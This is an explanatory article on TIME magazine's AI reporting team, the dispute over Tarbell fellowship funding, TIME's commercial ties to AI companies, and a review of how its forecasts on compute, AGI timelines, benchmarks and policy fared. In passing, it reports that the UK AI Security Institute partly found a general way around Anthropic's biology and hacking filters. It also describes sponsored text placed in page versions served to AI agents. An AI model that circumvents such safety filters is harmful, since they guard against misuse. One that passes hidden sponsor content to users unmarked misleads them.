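# TIME magazine's AI reporters: Andrew R. Chow, Will Henshall, Harry Booth, Tharin Pillay and their colleagues

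## Who the reporters are and who pays for the beat

TIME is an American news magazine, founded in 1923, with about a million print subscribers in the United States. Since 2023 it has assembled a group of reporters who spend much of their time on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is Billy Perrigo, a correspondent in London who became known for investigating technology companies. His colleagues on the beat have included Andrew R. Chow, Will Henshall, Harry Booth, Tharin Pillay and Nikita Ostrovsky, and in 2026 TIME hired two senior correspondents, Naomi Nix and Manisha Ganguly. Together they have covered the computing power behind AI, forecasts of its progress, AI policy in Washington, and safety at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models.

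The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, has paid some of TIME's junior AI reporters. The center gets much of its money from donors who worry about the dangers of AI. TIME also has business ties to the industry it covers. OpenAI licenses TIME's archive, and TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, runs the software company Salesforce.

### The reporters

Chow covered AI before TIME had a team for it. Early in 2023 he and Perrigo wrote a cover story on technology companies' rush into AI. In *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything*, an email to subscribers about that cover, they said that they followed AI for a living and still had trouble keeping up. Chow is now a technology correspondent in Washington. His TIME author page, *Andrew R. Chow*, lists his subjects as crypto, AI, tech regulation and culture. In the first half of 2026 he investigated injuries among workers at the Stargate data center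 in Abilene, Texas, reported on layoffs at Oracle and on AI tools for Muslim worship, and covered Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show.

Henshall was an editorial fellow in 2023, covering technology with a focus on AI. At the end of that year, his TIME author page, *Will Henshall*, listed twenty stories dated between 21 September and 15 December. He wrote about new American curbs on chip exports to China, President Biden's executive order on AI, the first international AI safety summit in Britain, and the November weekend when OpenAI had three chief executives. He also wrote about AI dating assistants, and about a college student who used AI to read part of a Roman scroll that Vesuvius had buried.

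Booth joined the London bureau in 2024, according to a staff memo that TIME (2026) published on 31 August. Much of his early work was on the magazine's annual lists, including the TIME100 AI. His author page, TIME's *Harry Booth*, includes interviews with chief executives, a statistical look at AI's harms, and stories about California's protections for AI whistleblowers and a Brazilian company that sells street surveillance. He shared the byline on two cover stories in early 2026. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) described the grassroots movement against data centers, and a March story gave an inside look at the AI company Anthropic.

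Pillay and Ostrovsky are the two reporters whose outside funding TIME discloses. Pillay's page, TIME's *Tharin Pillay*, describes him as an editorial fellow currently supported by the Tarbell Fellowship, and Ostrovsky's page, TIME's *Nikita Ostrovsky*, has a similar line. Pillay is interested in what AI does to people and in how odd the systems can be. He has written about why experts disagree on whether AI has a mind, chatbots that develop personalities, and why the best models of January 2026 were bad at Pokémon. Ostrovsky's stories, from December 2025 to June 2026, lean toward business and geopolitics, including Russia's shortage of chips, Elon Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI, and small firms that replace staff with AI agents.

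### How the beat grew

TIME cut staff in 2024, and the memo that announced the layoffs named AI as an area for growth. The following year Perrigo and Chow started an AI newsletter, *In the Loop*. Jacobs (2025), TIME's editor-in-chief, introduced it in the September magazine as part of a growing commitment to the subject. Pillay and other members of the team also wrote for it.

Jacobs and the executive editor, Alex Altman, announced the largest expansion in their August 2026 memo to all staff. Nix had joined two weeks earlier from *The Washington Post*, where she covered Meta and other social media companies. Her Washington brief at TIME covers policy, regulation and the technology industry's political influence. Ganguly, who led visual forensics at *The Guardian*, was to start in London on 1 November, covering AI and national security. She specialises in open-source intelligence, which means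 establishing facts from public material such as satellite images and posted videos. Booth became a staff writer and was due to move to San Francisco in January 2027 to cover the frontier labs.

According to the memo, Dayana Sarkisova, a senior editor, leads the coverage, and all these reporters work with her. Charlie Campbell contributes from Asia and reports to another editor, Gemma Fox. Jacobs and Altman planned to relaunch *In the Loop* within weeks and to publish it five days a week before the end of 2026. They also announced a TIME100 AI Leadership Forum in Washington for 2027, so part of the beat's growth is in events. By 30 October, Nix already had a cover story from Ohio on voters of both parties who oppose data centers. Newsroom America noted the story in its media monitor.

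Henshall, Pillay and Ostrovsky do not appear in the memo. Henshall's absence is unsurprising because his fellowship stories ran nearly three years earlier. Pillay and Ostrovsky are probably absent because their placements had ended or were about to. The newest stories on their author pages date from 15 and 18 June 2026, and the standard Tarbell placement for their year finished in May. However, Pillay's page still described him as a current fellow in August, and Tarbell does extend placements, so an extension is possible.

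### How the Tarbell fellowship works

Tarbell, which began in 2022, trains journalists to cover AI and then pays for them to work in established newsrooms. The year-long fellowship opens with a ten-week course on AI and the basics of journalism, and includes a week at a summit in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows then spend nine months, from September to May, as AI reporters at a host publication. The host and fellow can agree to extend the placement, and Tarbell was willing to fund extensions of up to 24 months for the class of 2025.

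Tarbell pays the stipend, so the newsroom gains a reporter at little or no cost. The stipend was at most $50,000 in 2025. For the class of 2026, it rose to between $60,000 and $80,000, or $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows who have at least five years' experience in journalism or AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*). TIME was a host in 2025, along with Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and *MIT Technology Review*.

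Tarbell also changed how it described its ideal applicant. For 2025, it wanted someone who hoped to build a career in journalism and was "concerned about the potential risks" of advanced AI. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asked instead for people who were "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology. *Tarbell Fellow* (2025), a job advertisement from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, described the aim in similarly neutral terms, as a network of reporters who understand AI's technical and ethical sides. The new wording no longer asked for a particular outlook, so a sceptic about AI risk could apply without feeling unwelcome.

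Tarbell's account of its own purpose still shows some of this outlook. Its appeal to donors on Manifund, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists the problems in the press that it hopes to address. Most are familiar complaints about shrinking newsrooms and neglected beats, but one is journalists' scepticism that "transformative AI", meaning AI that would remake society, could arrive within 20 years. By counting that doubt as a problem, Tarbell has taken a side on a question its fellows will report on, even if events have since made the doubt harder to sustain.

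The donors explain some of this. Many belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and has put a great deal of money into reducing risks from AI. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A directory entry, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists around ten more. They include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, as well as family foundations with no evident stake in the argument. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, which discloses this in its *Editorial standards and ethics*.

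According to the news site Semafor, TIME has had four of these fellows over several years. TIME's author pages identify Pillay and Ostrovsky as fellows. Henshall held the same title as Pillay, but his page named no funder, and Booth's page names none either. Their titles and ages when they arrived are not enough to count either man as a fellow.

### The dispute over the money

The fellowship became a public controversy in late 2025 because of a story by NBC News, not TIME. NBC had reported that OpenAI was making legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, revealed in Semafor that OpenAI had then complained privately to NBC. The company objected that Tarbell paid the reporter and was itself partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. According to Semafor, OpenAI did not object to the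 reporting itself. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure and a weaker one about the money. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes a $150,000 grant to a Tarbell program that pays established journalists for individual pieces of reporting, which is separate from the fellowship that paid NBC's reporter. Money for one program can free up money for another, so a reader would still want to know about the grant. But the grant does not fit the picture of a donor paying a reporter to write about the donor's troubles.

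Around the same time, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made a broader accusation. The conservative paper reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows across their host newsrooms and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It listed stories on chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, models that mislead their users, and the energy use of data centers. It added that the program had grown from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing large layoffs.

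The review does not compare the fellows with AI reporters whom Tarbell does not pay, which is an obvious gap. Technology desks everywhere regularly covered deepfakes, self-harm and data centers in 2025, and the Examiner concedes that fellows also wrote favourable stories. The two known fellows at TIME don't fit the description closely either. Four or five of the fifteen latest stories on Ostrovsky's page concern safety or the rules that companies set for their models. The rest include a story on a tool for diagnosing genetic disease and a profile of a self-driving car company. Pillay's stories are mostly about minds, personalities and habits, with one on a Senate bill to keep minors off AI chatbots. The choice of subjects at TIME does not look like a campaign, though headlines are weak evidence because a story's framing can also be slanted.

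TIME itself faced the charge in September 2026. On the 15th, Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described growing alarm inside AI companies after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The next day, Bolt's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, accused the magazine of concealing funding ties behind an alarmist cover. The date and subject suggest that Perrigo's story was the target. If so, the accusation fits poorly, because Perrigo is a staff correspondent and TIME's biography of him mentions no support from Tarbell. Any conflict of interest would have to come from the magazine's having hosted fellows, which is a much looser connection than a donor paying the author.

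Tarbell tells its critics that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, told Semafor that fellows and their newsrooms have full autonomy and that "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." Crosson also said OpenAI was trying to discredit reporting without addressing its findings. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company, who did not speak on the record, supported the claim of autonomy, saying that fellows answer to the host newsroom's editors.

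There is good reason to believe this, but it answers only half of the criticism. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, observed that Tarbell has already exercised its influence when it chooses the fellows. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a partisan attack from 2026, makes the same argument at length about Tarbell's grants for single stories, saying that a funder that picks the reporters has no need to touch their copy. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not on ideology. That is hard to reconcile with its 2025 request for people concerned about AI risk. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about selection, at least for the classes Tarbell recruited before it changed the wording.

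Tarbell's selection of fellows has probably not changed TIME's view of AI much. TIME's editors decide whether to take a fellow and what to run. Perrigo wrote the alarming cover that Townhall apparently had in mind, and Nix, a senior hire from the *Post*, wrote the Ohio cover on hostility to data centers. Without Tarbell, though, TIME would have published fewer AI stories, and probably fewer of the reflective kind that Pillay writes.

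Semafor's Tani credited Tarbell fellows with newsworthy scoops, including some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and thought OpenAI deserved close scrutiny. But he advised editors to think twice before accepting journalists paid by a group with a point of view, at a time when trust in the media is at a record low. Semafor disclosed that it had taken on a Tarbell fellow itself in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

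Naina Bajekal, TIME's former executive editor, is now director of communications at Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to the program that supplied the magazine with reporters. She told Semafor that the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions, and nothing in the public record contradicts that.

### TIME's business with AI companies

TIME's financial ties to AI companies have drawn less comment. Marc Benioff and his wife, Lynne, bought the magazine in 2018. Salesforce, the company he runs, sells AI agents to businesses and has invested in Anthropic, which is among the companies TIME's reporters write about most. Under a multi-year agreement TIME signed in 2024, OpenAI can use the magazine's archive, and ChatGPT cites and links to TIME.

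TIME has been open about having such deals. Jacobs told readers in 2025 that partnerships with AI companies like OpenAI had helped make TIME one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT. In the same letter he announced audio briefings made with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, and promised a "TIME AI Agent" that would let readers interact with the magazine's journalism. But a general statement in an editor's letter is less useful to readers than a disclosure in the relevant story. The August 2026 memo, which TIME published in its press room, praises a cover story based on "unprecedented access" to OpenAI without mentioning that OpenAI is a commercial partner. TIME had no duty to disclose the partnership in a staff memo, and the omission proves nothing about the story, but it does show how easily TIME can discuss its coverage of a company without mentioning their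 business relationship.

By the standard that critics apply to Tarbell, TIME's ties to OpenAI and Salesforce deserve at least as much attention, because those companies have revenue at stake, while Tarbell's donors have opinions about AI. If outside money influenced TIME's coverage, Tarbell's would make it more alarmed about AI, and OpenAI's would make it gentler on OpenAI. A reader who suspects one influence should also suspect the other. TIME at least names the funder on the Tarbell fellows' pages.

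The newest source of income is advertising that human readers may never see. When an AI agent fetches a page from TIME's site, the version it receives can include a sponsor's text, written as tables of facts and questions with answers, a format that language models process easily. On TIME's home page, the sponsor was the online bank Ally. In Perrigo's September cover story, an advertisement for the Project Management Institute appeared between the headline and the article. It promoted, among other things, a certificate in managing AI projects.

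Each block opens with a label that identifies it as sponsored content and names the sponsor, so TIME discloses the advertisement to the agent. The agent may or may not tell the person who asked for a summary. TIME also uses the format to advertise its own subscriptions. That advertisement appears in the version of Pillay's page for AI agents and includes a question about whether TIME is a reliable news source, with an answer that describes its newsroom and gives its circulation figures.

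## Reporting on computing power and forecasts of AI progress

Much of TIME's early reporting on the pace of AI consisted of forecasts for specific dates, several of which have now passed. The most useful story to check is *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), which Henshall wrote as a fellow. He argued that AI improves predictably because three inputs drive it, and that all three would keep growing for at least a few years.

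### The four charts

The inputs are compute, the computing power used to train an AI system; data, the examples it learns from; and algorithms, the methods that determine how much a developer gets out of the other two. Until about 2010, Henshall wrote, researchers concentrated on new techniques, and compute grew mainly because it became cheaper under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Then developers noticed that bigger models kept performing better and began to spend far more on training them.

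Henshall took this history from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that collects data on AI training and forecasts trends. Epoch also supplied the story's estimate of algorithmic progress and its forecast about data. The other people Henshall quoted, from a Senate hearing and podcasts, were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Both men's companies were raising billions of dollars on the expectation that bigger models would be better. Henshall quoted nobody who expected progress to stall, which is a weakness in a piece with that headline, though the headline has been right so far.

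Henshall began his account of computing power with the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on its left or right side. Training it took about 700,000 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10^25). That is 3 × 10^19 times as many, or about 65 doublings in 66 years.

Growth after 2010 was faster than that average. If compute had kept pace with Moore's law until then, it would have doubled about 26 times, leaving 39 doublings for the next 13 years, or one every four months. This split is rough, but the resulting rate is close to the current one. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the 65 doublings between the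 Perceptron and GPT-4 would have taken 28 years.

Better algorithms add to this. Epoch had found that they had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that rate still holds, more compute and better algorithms together are equivalent to using about 12 or 13 times more compute each year.

### A billion or a trillion

Henshall gave the wrong figure for the amount of data Meta used to train LLaMA, a language model released in 2023. He wrote that it was "around one billion data points", over 160 million times the Perceptron's six. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper in which Meta's researchers introduced the model, gives the figure as 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the two larger versions and 1 trillion for the two smaller ones.

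A different unit could in principle explain the gap. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which republishes Epoch's dataset, gives words as the unit for language. But Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) uses 0.75 words per token, and at that rate LLaMA's 1.4 trillion tokens are still about a trillion words. Documents would fit better. Meta's training text took up about 4.7 terabytes, so a billion documents would average a little under 5 kilobytes each, a plausible size for a web page. However, Henshall did not mention documents, and Epoch's *Trends in training dataset sizes* includes language datasets of up to 2 trillion data points.

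Someone probably wrote "billion" instead of "trillion", which made the figure a thousand times too small and Henshall's case look weaker than it was. TIME later corrected a much smaller error in the same story, about the number of years between the Perceptron and GPT-4, but didn't change "billion".

The breakdown of LLaMA's sources matches Meta's paper, with 67% from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and 4.5% each from GitHub and Wikipedia. It slightly understates the reliance on Common Crawl, because another 15% came from C4, a cleaned-up dataset drawn from the same archive.

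### How the predictions turned out

Henshall reported Epoch's forecast that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2026. In a later version of the paper behind that forecast, Villalobos et al. (2022) projected that models would use up all public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The supply looks less tight than the original date implied. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the largest training sets at about 20 trillion tokens and Common Crawl alone at more than 100 trillion. But much of Common Crawl is low quality, and Meta used several filters to remove the worst of it for LLaMA. It is hard to say whether the original forecast came true because there is no agreed line between high and low quality.

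More importantly, a shortage of data did not stop progress. Amodei had put the chance that a lack of data would interrupt scaling at "maybe a 10%". Since then, training compute has kept growing, and the best models have improved faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring models) into one scale. Its top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. One outcome cannot prove that 10% was the right number, but Amodei was right to expect no interruption. So was Sevilla, who told Henshall that developers would find ways around a shortage because they had not yet had a strong reason to look for them.

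Sevilla also expected growth in compute to slow eventually. He said that once extra spending bought too little improvement, compute would grow only as prices fell. This slowdown has not happened yet. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49× a year, which together roughly account for the observed 5× annual growth in compute. Most of the growth therefore comes from higher spending. If budgets stopped rising, compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

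One sign of strain is that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely, because they would eventually need all of them. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to last through 2030.

Amodei's other prediction was about misuse. He told the Senate hearing in July 2023 that within two to three years, AI could give a wide range of people scientific know-how that even experts then lacked, allowing more of them to "wreak havoc". Biology worried him most. In June 2026, a month before that period ended, his own company announced models that it considered dangerous in this way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* warns that they "pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" in hacking and biological research, where uplift means help that a person could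 not have found elsewhere, such as through a search engine. In one test, the models did better than specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

The capability therefore arrived about when Amodei said it would, but the wide access came only in part, if at all. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that send most questions about biology, and those about hacking, to a weaker model. It kept Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations. The filters are good but may not be perfect, since the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way around them in a short period of testing. Anthropic is also assessing its chief executive's forecast here, and a reputation for powerful models and careful safeguards helps it sell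 its models.

### When AI might match people

When AI will be able to do a particular job cannot be predicted from rapid growth in compute. Henshall (2024) took up that harder question five months later in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, which compared three ways of predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task a human can, will arrive.

Epoch's method started from scaling laws, the measured relationships between the compute used to train a language model and how well it predicts the next word. Its researchers assumed that a model able to reproduce scientific papers almost flawlessly could also do the work of writing them, and estimated when there would be enough compute to train one. The second method was a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, which the research project AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Of those, 1,712 answered the question about machines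 that outperform people at everything. The last method used forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by 31 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Chances given |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2060 |
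| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Epoch's model, as reported in January 2024 | AI causes a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution | 10% by 2025, 50% by 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The forecasts are about different events, so the dates are not strictly comparable. Henshall partly acknowledged this by quoting Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, who thought an industrial revolution was a higher bar than AGI. Besiroglu also said that Epoch's researchers tended to expect slower progress than their model predicted.

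Henshall was less careful about when people had made their forecasts. He described the superforecasters' scepticism in the present tense, but they had answered between June and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI researchers' 50% date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the superforecasters might well have changed their minds too.

He described the heads of the AI companies as outliers. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought it could come in four or five years. Amodei had said in August 2023 that "human-level" AI could be two to three years away. Amodei's date now looks somewhat early, but the others could still prove right, and the newest forecasts are much closer to the company heads' predictions than to the surveys'.

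The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. One small group's view cannot replace a new survey of thousands of researchers, but the Epoch Capabilities Index also supports the forecast. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of five points over the previous best, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

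Henshall's story holds up reasonably well because he gave several answers and explained why they differed. The experts' average answer alone would now be a poor guide to what forecasters expect.

### What training costs

TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, published in June 2024, covered the spending behind the growth in computing power. Its subject and reliance on Epoch AI suggest that Henshall wrote it, but TIME's redesigned site shows no byline to confirm this.

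The story reported a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University. They estimated each model's compute cost from the price of the chips that trained it, counting only the share of the chips' working life used in training. By this measure, the cost of compute for the largest training runs was doubling every nine months. Ben Cottier, who led the study, expected runs costing $1 billion "by 2027, maybe sooner". For four models, the researchers also estimated staff costs by multiplying the number of people credited on the paper announcing each model by typical pay and time. Staff accounted for between 29% and 49% of the total, though an author list is a crude guide to how much work each person did.

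Amodei's figures were higher. He had told TIME that models due later in 2024 would cost around $1 billion to develop, which suggested $10 billion for the generation after that. Cottier thought costs might exceed the historical trend for a couple of years and then return to it.

The first half of Cottier's forecast has held. A doubling every nine months is growth of about 2.5× a year, and Epoch AI's current estimate is 3.5×. Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. From that level in early 2023, even the slower rate would bring the cost to $1 billion before the end of 2025, though this is an extrapolation because labs rarely publish the cost of a single run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That figure includes running models for customers, so it does not confirm that any one model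 cost as much as Amodei predicted.

TIME also warned that only very rich organizations could keep up, and named Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and a research institute funded by the United Arab Emirates. The general point still looks right, but the list left out Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, which runs the largest known AI data center.

### Tests that models outgrow

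By the end of 2024, researchers were struggling to measure the progress this spending had produced. In *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, Pillay (2024) described how quickly benchmarks were becoming too easy. AI systems took five years to beat people at an image recognition challenge that began in 2010. GLUE, a language test from 2018, lasted one year, and its harder replacement lasted two.

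The story's main example was FrontierMath, a set of about 300 original problems that Epoch AI wrote with more than 60 mathematicians. About a quarter are at the level of an olympiad for gifted school students, half need graduate training, and the rest come from the edge of current research. Epoch AI keeps almost all of them secret to keep the answers out of models' training data. In November 2024 the available models scored only 2%. A month later OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2%. Pillay rightly called this astonishing, although a model could in theory score 25% by solving only the easiest quarter of the problems. By late 2026 AI systems had solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so even the hardest part of FrontierMath no longer marks the limit of what AI can do.

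Pillay also covered RE-Bench, in which the nonprofit METR gave people and AI agents the same seven engineering tasks from AI research. The agents did best when they had between 30 minutes and two hours. With more time, they tended to get "stuck in a rut", as METR's Hjalmar Wijk put it, because they could not recover from early mistakes. Later models have largely overcome that limit in software work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase at the payments company Stripe, a job that would have taken a team more than two months.

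Two of Pillay's later stories followed AI agents through long, loosely defined tasks, which they still struggled with. The first, in November 2025, was about the AI Village, in which, as TIME described it, the nonprofit Sage set up models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and elsewhere to work alongside each other. The agents usually get a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event together or competing, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*.

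The Village has no pass mark, so no model can beat it, but it does reveal habits that short tests miss. Agents keep exhaustive records and then fail to go back to them, a habit that has persisted through several generations of models. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, a 2026 magazine article, describes this habit and adds that agents even write guides for new agents without telling them where to find the guides.

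Pillay's other story, *Why the World's Best AIs Are Bad at Pokémon*, was out of date within months. When it appeared on 13 January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was progressing very slowly through Pokémon Red, a children's game from the 1990s. It once spent weeks searching an office building for a key card, and ignored the card when it saw it. The details come from *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Julian Bradshaw edited and a friend mostly wrote. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. The headline was too broad even in January, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed the companion game, Pokémon Blue, in May 2025.

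Gemini had more help when it won. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and passes on its button presses. A harness can also supply maps or plan routes. Before Claude's winning run, the developer of its harness added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, and nobody tested the older models with them. The post attributed Claude's win to many small improvements, the most important being that Opus 4.7 could see the floor switches that had stopped earlier versions.

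In June 2026, Fable 5 completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only images of the screen, which removed most of the doubt about the harness. qingze reported repeating the run independently in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*. Neither run shows how well a model would do in an unfamiliar game, because the internet is full of Pokémon walkthroughs and models have memorized parts of them.

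## Reporting on AI policy in Washington and the fight over data centers

Since 2023, TIME's coverage of AI policy has largely been about rules that never passed or did not last. On 25 October 2023, TIME published Henshall's story "Federal AI Regulation Draws Nearer". Three years later, Congress had still not passed a general law on AI. Presidents had made policy by executive order, and states had written their own laws. People uneasy about AI had had the most effect through local fights over data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models.

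### The Senate forums and Biden's order

Henshall's October story covered the second AI Insight Forum, one of a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held to educate senators. TIME counted 21 guests, including venture capitalists, academics and civil rights campaigners. The meeting was closed to the public, so the story relied on a press release from Schumer's office for what they discussed. At the first forum, which drew the heads of most large technology companies, Schumer had asked whether some sort of legislation would be necessary, and everyone agreed. At the second, he asked for a show of hands on federal funding.

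The unanimity meant little, because a company that wanted a strict licensing agency and one that wanted a weak federal law to replace strict state laws could both raise a hand for "some sort of legislation". The headline presented agreement on the need for a law as progress towards passing one.

Henshall was more sceptical a week later, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), he pointed out that the 63-page order did not explain what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to step in and perhaps order the model's deletion. But Charles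 Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, thought that would stretch the Defense Production Act, the national security law on which Biden had based the reporting requirement.

Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the consequences "totally unclear" and said that the next step was up to Congress. TIME mentioned only her think tank affiliation, but she was also on the board of OpenAI, one of the few companies the requirement was meant for. Later that month, she and other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Her criticism was sound, but TIME should have told readers about her board seat.

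The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 had used. Epoch then estimated that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, the largest models would pass the threshold a little over a year after GPT-4. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, called compute a "crude proxy" for what a model can do. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, said a fixed threshold gave companies a reason to stay just below it.

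Kaushik also thought the order had a better chance than most because the president and senior staff supported it. He contrasted it with Donald Trump's 2019 order on AI, which only one department had carried out properly. But that support depended on who was president, and Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Toner's point has held up better than Kaushik's, since a law would have been much harder to undo.

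### Chips and lobbyists

Export controls continued after Biden left office but changed direction repeatedly. In *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, Henshall (2023) explained new rules meant to close loopholes in the 2022 controls. The Commerce Department also asked for comments on further steps, such as limits on cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Scharre told Henshall that the administration wanted an approach that was "flexible and adaptable to how the industry responds".

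Scharre was right that the rules would keep changing, though some later changes loosened them. Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* reports that the Trump administration halted exports of AI chips to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipping its H20 processors. The 2023 story explained why the controls existed, but its readers could not have guessed how quickly Washington would bargain over them.

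Henshall covered AI lobbying in a story that appeared in print as *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024). Using data from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, he reported that the number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Of the 451, 334 had never lobbied on AI before.

These counts overstate the change somewhat. OpenSecrets searched lobbying disclosures for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so a company that had always lobbied Congress entered the count once it mentioned AI on a form. Two congressional staff members told Henshall that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that all of them now wanted to talk about AI. Only 117 of the organizations counted in 2023 were not new, so at least 41 of those counted in 2022 had dropped out a year later, presumably some of them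 because they stopped using the words.

Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $80,000. But organizations report only a total for all subjects, so nobody could tell how much of the money went to lobbying on AI.

The story's main finding was that companies supported stricter regulation in public than in private. Altman and Amodei had called for regulation in front of senators, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a federal licensing system. But people who had attended closed meetings or knew about them said the companies pushed there for permissive or voluntary rules. The evidence was thin. It consisted mainly of accounts from staff members and advocates, several of them anonymous, and did not connect any particular company to any particular request. Kaushik, by then at an advisory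 firm, said more charitably that most companies were trying to help write sensible laws while looking after their profits.

Later events made the finding more believable. The article *Over 500 organizations have lobbied the White House and Congress on AI* names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta as backers of a campaign to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Spending on AI lobbying also kept rising, reaching a record $130 million in 2025 according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic set their own records in early 2026.

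### The attempt to stop state laws

That campaign became the main AI story in Congress in 2025, and Chow covered it for TIME. Preemption is a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. The House approved a ten-year version in May as part of a tax and spending bill that passed by one vote. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

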